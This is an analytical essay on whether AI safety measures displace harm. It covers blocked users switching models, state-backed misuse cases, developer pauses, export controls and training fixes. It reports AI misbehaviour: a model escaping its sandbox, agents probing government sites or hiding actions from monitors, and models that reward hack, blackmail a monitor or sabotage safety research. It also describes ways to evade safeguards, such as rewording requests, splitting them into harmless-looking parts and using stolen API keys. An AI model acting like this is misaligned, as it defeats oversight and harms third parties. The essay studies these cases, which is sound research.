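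Some displaced activity moves into private channels. When HackForums banned booter adverts, sellers and customers scattered across groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram. Vu and colleagues could monitor many of the Telegram channels, but Discord often banned groups too quickly for them to build a complete record.

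## AI misuse: what blocked users can do next

When an AI model refuses a request, the user can reword it. If the company bans them, they can open a new account, try another company's model, run an open-weight model, go back to the tools they used before, or give up. The company can see a user reword a request and may recognise a banned user who opens a new account, but the other options take the user outside its service.

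The evidence therefore comes from separate, partial sources. AI companies publish accounts of operations they have shut down, criminologists read what offenders tell each other about AI, and government researchers test how much help different models give. None of these sources contain data on whether blocked users moved to another model, so they don't provide a displacement share. They do show which substitutes were available to users and how good those substitutes were.

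Counts of bans don't fill the gap, because one person can use many accounts. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If each hacker behind them also used 29 accounts, the 832 would belong to fewer than 30 people.

Anthropic also concluded from these accounts that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Displacement depends more on how long a user's motive lasts and how much they can spend on moving elsewhere. Casual users, professional criminals and state-backed groups differ in both.

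### Casual users

Companies publish little about casual users, who have little skill and no organisation behind them. Anthropic selects its most notable cases to publish and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

Rewording the request is the easiest option for a blocked user. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rewording helps. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote scripts that asked for help at each stage of a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. They ran the scripts on fourteen models in 20,088 tests. An automated grader scored how usable each answer was on a scale from 1 to 6. A 1 meant a refusal, a 2 generic information, a 3 a draft that needed more work, a 4 material ready for use, and a 6 a tool that needed almost no human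 direction.

The models gave little help, and 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2. Hiding the criminal purpose raised the score by 0.86 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 1.25 to 2.03, roughly the difference between a refusal and generic information.

A blocked user could gain more by switching models. Two of the fourteen were open-weight models that other people had altered to seldom refuse. These gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of tests, compared with 5.6% across all fourteen, mostly because they refused less often. On a separate scale for finding and organising information, they scored highly in 10.7% of tests, compared with 7.5% overall, and the best model on that scale was an ordinary commercial model.

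At these rates, displacement can cancel the gain even if only a small share of users move. Suppose 100 people each ask a hosted model for help with a scam, and stricter safeguards reduce the number who get usable material from about 6 to none. If 25 of them then ask an altered model that helps 22.5% of the time, about 6 get usable material. The displacement share is close to 100%, even though three quarters of the users gave up.

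A blocked user also needs only one lenient model. Mai and colleagues found that the choice of model affected usability more than the wording did, so a refusal by the strictest company achieves less when a laxer one is just as easy to reach. But nobody in these tests chose to switch models, and the scripts did not react to a refusal as a person would. The tests therefore measure what someone could gain by switching, not how many people would switch. They also used models from 2024 and 2025, and more elaborate attempts to get round the safeguards might have obtained more.

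Finding an altered model is harder than the tests imply. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 discussions on 21 criminal forums from the first seven months of 2025. In about 40% of them, the participants seemed to know no more about AI than ordinary chatbot users. Beginners asked where to find criminal chatbots such as FraudGPT or DarkGPT, and experienced members often told them these were scams. One user offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model that would answer questions about illegal hacking.

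Buyers of cut-price access run a similar risk. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude. Customers' requests went to a different model, and the seller's software stole their Anthropic logins. Fraud of this kind makes switching harder for anyone who can't tell a working tool from a fake, much as the closure of a forum's booter section made suppliers harder to find. It doesn't stop a casual user from trying another well-known chatbot, which takes a few minutes.

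### Skilled criminals

Experienced forum members knew about open-weight models and liked that they had fewer restrictions and no company monitoring their use, but generally thought them weaker than the leading commercial models. Of the 61 discussions of legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. Ways to bypass the safeguards of commercial models made up 12.8% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded. So in early 2025, many skilled users seem to have responded to a refusal by trying again with the same model.

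The study covers what offenders discussed, and they may have acted differently. Some contributors were probably undercover analysts, and people with a valuable method have good reason not to share it. The study also can't show whether anyone who praised an open-weight model had switched to it after a refusal or a ban.

Some criminals keep spare accounts. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of accounts used to write malware to one Russian-language operator who managed several at once. Banning one account does little to disrupt that operator, just as drug dealers who already sold on two markets mostly kept selling when police closed one.

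Others use stolen API keys, the codes that connect software to a paid AI account. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic, his campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

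Banning a thief's own account does not stop them from using a stolen key, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. If bans push criminals towards stolen keys, the displacement is malign, because a third party pays for the attack and may be suspected of it. But stolen keys also save thieves money and can be resold, so they would be worth stealing even if companies banned nobody. The cases show that stolen access works as a substitute, but not that bans increased its use.

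Criminals can also return to older tools. OpenAI observed in October 2025 that users were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's later cyber cases involved much more autonomous use of AI, but the AI mostly replaced labour, and none of the cases depended on a technique entirely new to defenders.

Banning a gang from a hosted AI model can prevent harm even if the gang keeps stealing. Suppose the gang can rob 12 companies a month with the model and 4 without AI. If the ban leaves it working without AI, 4 of the 12 blocked thefts reappear, so the displacement share is 33%. If the gang instead switches to an open-weight model that lets it rob 10 companies a month, the share is 83%.

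A few offenders don't use AI, so blocking access doesn't affect them. Some forum members refused to use it at all, and one seller boasted that his code was not AI-generated. A banned user may also give up AI without giving up crime, and a company that can no longer see what he does can't tell whether he has given up both.

### State-backed groups

Some state-backed groups go to considerable trouble to keep using American models, even though they seem well placed to replace whatever an American company withholds. They have lasting motives, paid staff and, in some countries, domestic models to fall back on.

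OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks of accounts that probably originated in China. One wrote posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. Its operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so both networks disguised their location to use it. They could have used Chinese models instead, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why they didn't.

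Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or the operators knew it better. Either would make it harder to switch to another model, which would suggest that a ban hinders such a group. But OpenAI sees only the operators who chose its product. It had reported in February 2026 that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, and groups that follow this policy would not appear in its records. The two networks could be a small remnant of a much larger effort that has already moved to local models.

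Anthropic found several operations that had a substitute in place, or had finished the relevant work, before it acted.

| Operation | What the ban interrupted | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of mobile phones in Mali | Software design and engineering | The installed system, which runs on local models |
| Electronic warfare software in China | Further development with Claude | A self-hosted model that the developer had connected to the software |
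| Guided weapons in Yemen | Work on guidance software | A simulation toolkit that runs offline |

The Malian system covers about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the design work but not the deployment. The harm was already beyond the company's control, so it did not have to be displaced to continue. A displacement share would be the wrong measure here, because it would count the system's continued operation as a response to the ban.

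The Yemeni case suggests that hosted models can still be hard to replace. The developers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. They had their offline toolkit by the time of the ban, but it evidently didn't do everything they wanted. Anthropic does not name a sponsor for the group, so it may not be state-backed.

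Refusals had uneven effects. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. If the new version no longer identified anyone, the displacement was benign, since the propaganda continued but put fewer people in danger. A refusal in China prevented very little. Claude refused to produce a report for a user connected to a police academy, but he reworded the request and obtained guidance that listed ten private citizens as targets for "control".

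A high refusal rate can hide the same problem. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. The safeguards were less consistent when each request looked harmless on its own, and he still built a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. The 90% refusal rate covered only the requests that were easy to recognise, so it greatly overstated how much of the project the company had blocked.

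### Several models at once

The closest thing to an observed case of displacement comes from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform, meaning someone had resumed activity that OpenAI had previously acted against. Anthropic investigated and found an operator using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, instructing it to make them look like the views of ordinary Kenyans.

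The case counts as displacement only if he turned to Claude because OpenAI had banned him. Anthropic does not say which service he used first, so he may have used both all along. If displacement is measured by harm, the case would add little to the total, because Anthropic judged that the tweets had not reached any real audience.

The groups that OpenAI catches increasingly use several models. In October 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably of Russian origin, that had returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. WPTV's *'Evolution, not revolution'* names Claude among the models that groups in the same set of cases used alongside ChatGPT. By February 2026 OpenAI had warned that a single operation might use different models for different parts of its work.

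The models in these cases were often complements, used together for different tasks. The Russian group needed a video generator whether or not OpenAI banned the group, and the propagandist in Bangladesh probably sent his image prompts to another company because Claude did not make images. Still, someone who already has accounts with three companies can move work between them with almost no effort, so the spread of this practice makes future displacement easier even where it is not itself displacement. Some of the apparent increase in the use of several companies' models may also come from investigators getting better at noticing it.

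### How far behind the open-weight substitute is

A blocked user who moves to an open-weight model loses more the further such models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Given these figures, the criminal forums' verdict looks out of date. The institute estimates that the best open-weight models of July 2026 could do the cyber work that the best closed models did between about December 2025 and March 2026. The commercial models that forum members preferred in early 2025 were older than those closed models.

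A lag of a few months can still make a large difference to what an attacker achieves. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights later that month. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. If the damage comes in the final steps, a model that stops halfway may be a poor substitute for an attacker who can't finish the attack alone, though a skilled attacker might need help only with the first half.

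The lag also applies to the best models, which many users don't need. An open-weight model could probably have written the Kenyan tweets years ago, so for that purpose there is no lag. In the cases it published, Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The one exception was an illicit attempt to copy a model's abilities. Hackers, propagandists and weapons developers used its weaker models. Anthropic credits the safeguards on the strongest models for limiting their use in hacking. But if the weaker models were good enough for these users, open-weight models were closer to being an adequate substitute than a comparison with the strongest closed model suggests.

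Some attackers want the most capable models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated aim of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes and failed. He evidently thought the model's advantage over those already available was worth a great deal of work.

Users also need hardware to run an open-weight model, which the lag does not measure. The largest of these models are far too big for a home computer, so a casual user must use a smaller, weaker one or pay someone to host a large one. A government or a well-funded gang can buy or rent the machines. The same four-month lag may therefore seriously hinder a casual user but barely affect a well-funded group.

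### What a delay is worth

Even if everyone eventually moves to open-weight models, a delay is useful when defenders can make repairs in the meantime. Suppose a new closed model makes it easy to find a certain kind of software flaw, and defenders fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model with the same ability is released four months later, attackers can use it to look for only the 41% of flaws that are left. After seven months, 21% are left. Defenders may also work faster because they can use the closed model during those months.

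The argument is weaker for fraud. A software company can send a patch to millions of customers, but no similar fix protects people from a convincing romance scam. Banks could use four months to improve their checks on suspicious payments, but they might not. If a restriction only postpones the same scams, its displacement share will be close to 100% once the follow-up is long enough.

Harm can also become harder to detect when blocked users move to open-weight models. A company that hosts a model can notice an operation while users are still building it. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The ban came before the sites had built a real audience. When Anthropic found the ShinyHunters affiliates, it contacted victims as well as the authorities. A user who runs an open-weight model on his own machine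 leaves no record of that use with an AI company.

This loss can push the displacement share above 100%. In a hypothetical case, ten criminal operations use a hosted model, and the company detects and stops three, so seven succeed. Stricter refusals then drive all ten to self-hosted models that nobody monitors, which prevents seven successes on the hosted model. If the self-hosted models work just as well, all ten operations succeed there, and the displacement share is 10/7, or 143%. If those models are weaker and only six operations succeed, the share is 6/7, or 86%, and the refusals have reduced the total number of successes by one.

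The example is deliberately extreme. In practice, some users would give up and others would keep trying the hosted model. Forum members kept using commercial models even though experienced members warned that the companies were watching, which suggests that many people stay for the quality and convenience. Monitoring also misses some misuse. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without triggering its safeguards. If the company would never have noticed a user, it loses no useful warning when that user leaves.

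The case for refusing is strongest when the user's substitute is much weaker, defenders can use a delay well, or a single success would be disastrous. Letting a suspect continue in order to monitor them is easier to defend when a good substitute is readily available and the company can intervene before anyone gets hurt. This approach resembles the Dutch police's decision to keep a drug market running for almost a month, and it has the same drawback, since the company may be helping with the harm it wants to prevent.

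### Benefits that spread between companies

The Kenyan case also shows how one company can help protect another's service. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to remove an account it might not have found by itself. Anthropic, in turn, shares what it learns about influence networks with other companies and researchers. In weapons cases where it found the same people on other platforms, it passed on its findings so that those companies could act too.

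This is diffusion of benefits if the tips reduce harm that the receiving company would otherwise have missed. Neither company publishes the figures needed to measure this, such as how many tips it receives and how many lead to a ban that its own detection would not have produced. The Kenyan case shows that the mechanism works, but not that it has prevented much harm, because the operation had no real audience. Anthropic also uses each case to build automatic detection of similar behaviour, which could stop people unconnected to the original user.

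Fear may also deter people from misusing other AI services. Dupont and colleagues found that many forum members believed OpenAI and Anthropic actively help the police. Members also suspected that criminal AI services might be police traps or might steal their customers' data. If such suspicions make someone abandon a plan, monitoring by the two companies has reduced crime on services they don't control, through the deterrence that Clarke and Weisburd described. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could strengthen this deterrence by flooding forums with fake criminal tools.

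The same fear can lead to displacement, since forum members recommended local models so that nobody else could read their conversations. Which response is more common probably depends on whether people can install and run such a model. When companies act separately, banned users can move to another hosted model, whose provider may catch them again. If companies share intelligence and all ban the same users at once, some casual users will probably stop, but determined ones will have more reason to set up their own models, and the companies will then have no new information about them to share.

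## Pauses, rules and export controls: does AI development move?

A company that refuses a request may lose a user to a rival, and one that stops training new models may lose its place at the front of the industry. According to the leakage argument against acting alone, less careful developers will then take that place, leaving the world no safer and perhaps less safe. People make the same argument about countries that adopt strict rules.

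The argument conflates the claim that rivals may carry on as before with the claim that they may do more than they otherwise would, because customers, staff and investors leave the company that slowed down. Only the extra activity is displacement, but rivals that carry on as before also limit what a pause achieves. Suppose a developer is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. The rival reaches the next level of capability first, four weeks later than the leader would have, so the six-week pause delays that capability by only four weeks. If the leader had no lead, its pause would cause no delay.

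A pause could also slow rivals down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. If so, followers may have less to copy and less reason to hurry when the leader slows. If the rival in the example were delayed by a week, the world would gain five weeks.

### Anthropic's change of policy

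Anthropic makes the full leakage argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework it rewrote in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old version required Anthropic to stop training once its AI reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new version drops that pledge. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened.

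Anthropic's promises about highly capable models now depend on its competitors. If it has a significant lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it still has that lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. It makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

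This fits the arithmetic above, since a pause achieves most when the lead is long. However, Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to conclude that it doesn't. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it, but a promise to pause would give more assurance to anyone deciding whether to slow down alongside it.

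The rewrite shows that the leakage argument influences a leading developer, but not that leakage occurs. Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. Tests often left the company unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strongest security measures may be impossible for any company without government help. Anthropic had also introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost.

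In the same post, Anthropic claims some diffusion of benefits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and some companies later added filters against bioweapons requests. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced them, but all these companies faced the same public concern about AI, and some might have written such policies anyway.

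### The pauses of 2026

Semafor reports that shortly before the rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Two companies slowed down on their own, without regulation, before the end of the year.

OpenAI was the first to pause frontier training. It did so in August, and moved resources to safety work, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links a second pause, in September, to AI agents' unexpected probing of government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training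 resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Nobody trains and tests a frontier model in ten days, so both companies must have begun the work well before OpenAI stopped. The launches show that rivals carried on during the pause, but not that they did more because of it.

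According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came at a real competitive cost, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The cost could be lost customers or only expensive chips standing idle. If customers moved to a company with equally good safeguards, the displacement share would be high for sales but low for harm.

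Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay a precaution, not a response to an incident. Smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so some of the blocked progress will reappear inside the company. If that research recovered two of the six weeks, the displacement share would be 33% before any rival had reacted.

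Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. Amodei proposes a law that would make all developers wait 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The longer wait would apply only when the new model is much more capable, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept much more delay when its rivals must accept it too.

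We can't estimate a displacement share from these events. If rivals had gained everything OpenAI lost in September, one of them might have released its next model about 11 days early. Anthropic's own schedule then moved by six weeks, so outsiders couldn't have noticed an 11-day shift in a rival's schedule. The record is consistent with a share of zero or of 100%. Two companies slowed down within four months, but that doesn't show that caution spread from one to the other, because both were responding to the same run of incidents and the same public alarm. It does show that a leading developer can stop for 11 days on its own. The leakage argument matters most for pauses of many months, which nobody has tried.

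The September pause probably reduced risk outside OpenAI. During it, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and in the process found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they released updated versions only after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. This is a small diffusion of benefits, though OpenAI could have run the same tests without stopping its training.

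### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promptly pledged to match this, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. By November evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House and the main AI companies had advocated similar steps in a voluntary accord.

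Altman's pledge to match Anthropic is better evidence of one company influencing another than the similar frameworks of 2023. But OpenAI had already let outsiders review its internal systems. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out a pilot review. According to The Straits Times, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review makes it plausible that embedded evaluators reduce harm. How much Anthropic's example added depends on how far OpenAI would have extended such reviews anyway.

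Amodei explains such imitation as a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He bases this on his own experience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to have this influence, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. If he is right, the benefit of better practices has to be weighed against the risk from that extra competition, and nobody has measured either.

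### Chips that get round export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chips are physical objects, so their movement should be easier to track than a change in a company's plans. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes chip smuggling as common, often in batches of a few thousand, but increasingly difficult. The US government plans to require that chips be able to verify their location, and Nvidia has built the technology to do this.

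Smuggling on that scale shows that the controls leak, but Redwood doesn't give the total number of chips smuggled or the number blocked, so it's unclear how much they leak. The displacement share would also be higher if Chinese companies rented chips in a third country or bought domestic ones, because a count of smuggled chips would leave those out.

The results of chip restrictions are also hard to interpret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months while the restrictions were in force. Smuggled chips or better training methods may have helped narrow the gap, and it might have narrowed faster without the restrictions.

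Abiri uses the figure to argue against sacrificing safety rules for speed, since a lead that disappears within months is worth little. This is a good reply to anyone who claims deregulation would bring a lasting advantage. But a small gap also supports the leakage argument, because a close rival can overtake a developer that pauses.

### Can developers leave?

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may respond to demanding safety audits by moving to countries with laxer rules, but it cites no developer that has done so. In *AI regulation*, the legal scholars Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain that the fear is reasonable because a company can supply a digital service from anywhere, and customs officers cannot seize it at a port as they can a car. Google, for example, scanned library books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable,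 and still offered the service in Europe. Some governments also attract companies by keeping rules light, as Ireland did within the European Union.

Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider such evasion relatively rare, partly because governments can extend their rules to foreign suppliers. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider whose system affects the European market, wherever the provider is based. Leaving Europe therefore does little to avoid the rules unless the company also gives up its European customers. Copyright may be one exception, because it is unclear whether European law covers training that takes place elsewhere. This gives developers a reason to train outside Europe.

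Apple and Meta have instead withheld some of their AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Little harm has moved if Europeans then use another model that follows the rules, but some has if they download one without safeguards. Lancieri and colleagues also treat such decisions as pressure on regulators, so a withheld product is poor evidence that the company could not have complied.

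Redwood argues that the US government could easily stop American developers from leaving. Moving advanced chips abroad counts as an export, which the president can block without Congress. Emergency powers would also let him freeze a developer's money and intellectual property. A frontier company would have to move millions of chips, and at 3,000 per shipment, one million would take more than 330 shipments. If it left them behind, it would lose access to any bank that wants to do business in the United States and would struggle to buy replacements, because the government could press chipmakers not to sell to it.

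This is a strong case against a sudden departure, though it assumes that the government would want to stop one. Redwood also expects resistance to a gradual move, but admits that it found no good estimates of where every company's computing power is. The barriers are also specific to the United States, since a smaller country that adopted strict rules would have no comparable control over chips and banks.

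Development can also move without anybody relocating, as when an American AI company slows down and loses customers to a Chinese one. Export controls may limit this shift, even if some chips get past them. In the market model described earlier, rivals replace little of the lost supply when they cannot easily expand, and a company short of chips can't serve many new customers. American safety rules should therefore cause less leakage while the chip controls hold.

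Fear of leakage can block regulation even if no AI development would have moved. Redwood notes that AI companies have tried to use the threat of relocation to prevent regulation. Lancieri and colleagues report that technology companies successfully pressed California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024 by appealing to the race for innovation.

### Remedies borrowed from carbon policy

The closest AI equivalent of a carbon border charge is a condition on market access. The EU's AI Act already works this way, and United Nations University proposes requiring "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained and tested its model, before the model can be sold. Like border charges, such conditions can't cover everything done abroad. They don't bind a developer that never sells in the regulated market, and they might miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.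 Partly for this reason, Amodei wants a law to cover models in internal use.

Countries could also recognise each other's safety audits, so that a developer needs to pass only once. This would make compliance cheaper and weaken one motive for avoiding strict countries. But developers could then look for the most lenient auditor whose audits the other countries accept, so the standard of the audits would matter more than how many countries recognise them.

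*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph's article on the World Economic Forum's website, makes the most ambitious proposal. It suggests capping the total computing power used for high-stakes training runs and letting developers trade permits for it. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For example, if a careful developer needed 0.8 permits per unit of computing and a careless one needed 1.5, the careful developer would need 80 permits for a run of 100 units and the careless one would need 150.

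A cap of this kind would bring the waterbed effect to AI. If the careful developer cancelled its run and sold the 80 permits, the careless one could use them to train with 53 more units. The displacement share would be 53% by computing power, but 100% by risk if the weights were accurate. A voluntary pause would then not reduce total risk unless the developer kept its permits or the regulator cancelled them. However, total risk would stay under the cap, which no unilateral pause can guarantee. A cap in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to expand.

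Christoph concedes several limits. Computing power is not itself a harm, and regulators would have to decide which training runs are high-stakes. Developers might split their work into pieces small enough to fall below the threshold, which would be displacement through a change of method. Governments could use the monitoring to surveil private companies. Carbon markets also took years to calibrate, with too many permits at first and questionable offsets.

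OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit capability directly. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would verify compliance or any penalty for violations. Computing power is a cruder guide to danger, but cloud companies already meter it to bill customers.

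## Trained models: when one fault is corrected, do others grow or shrink?

A thief deterred by a patrol still wants money, so he may steal elsewhere. Training can produce a similar pattern in an AI model, whether or not the model wants anything, because it keeps rewarding success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader runs tests on the model's code, the model can score well by solving the problem or by cheating the tests. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking. If a developer penalises only one way of cheating, training can still reward the others.

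Suppose that before training, a model ends the program before the tests run in 20% of attempts, writes the expected answers into its code in 15%, solves the problem honestly in 5% and fails in the rest. Suppose also that training makes the three successful methods more common in proportion, until failures disappear. Their shares become 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. If a penalty removes the reward for ending the program early, the second kind of cheating rises to 75% and honest solutions rise to 25%. The penalty has blocked 50 points of cheating and added 37.5, so the displacement share is 75%. In general it is

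b ÷ (b + h)

where b is how often the model used the other ways of cheating before training, and h is how often it solved the problem honestly. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the share is 100%.

This is a simplification, but it explains why repairing one flaw at a time may achieve little. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking in large models is no longer just a collection of local bugs.

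Training can also change behaviour that nobody rewarded or penalised. A correction that reduces faults it didn't target is the counterpart of diffusion of benefits. Faults can spread to untargeted behaviour in the same way.

### Reward hacking that spreads

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which bad behavior learned on one task spread to others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also found it in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Those models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

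Of the mitigations that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested, inoculation prompting most reliably stopped reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. During training, they added an instruction that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated, so the only benefit was that other faults did not grow. Because the instruction did not reduce the cheating, there was no blocked harm to displace.

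Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They averaged ten scores for misalignment. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model draws another into risky scenarios and a judge scores the result. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Closing every known loophole in the tests also prevented the rise.

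They then tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, before letting it learn to cheat. In interviews the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but it became more misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

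That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), though it comes from one model and one set of tasks. The documents had already raised the blackmail score before the model learned to cheat, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded the blackmail test. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misbehaviour. A developer who checked only the model's stated views would have counted the documents as a success.

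Inoculation prompting does not always work either. Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a single instruction describing the model as a malicious and evil assistant substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

Another form of advance inoculation worked better than the synthetic documents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested models after further training on risky advice. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on similar questions and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. The 24-point improvement outside the target was 86% of the 28-point improvement inside it, a large diffusion of benefits. However, the inoculation limited the damage from later training and did not correct a fault that the model already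 had.

### Faults that return in other contexts

A fault may disappear in ordinary use but return when the model receives particular instructions. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers in 2% of cases without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), compared with 11% for models without inoculation. With some system prompts, the rate in inoculated models rose to 13%.

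The fault may have survived in conversations with a trigger rather than moved there, although this looks like displacement. Suppose that models without inoculation misbehave in 11% of conversations whatever the instructions, while inoculated models misbehave in 13% of conversations with a trigger and 2% of the rest. Inoculation then reduces total misbehavior unless more than about 82% of conversations contain a trigger. But if attackers learn the triggers, an average over ordinary conversations will be a poor measure of the risk.

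Developers may be able to predict some triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. Developers can start their search with such prompts, much as evaluators use familiarity decay to focus on the streets near a patrol. The same paper notes that mixing harmless examples into the training data, or adding them afterwards, can also leave faults that return in some contexts.

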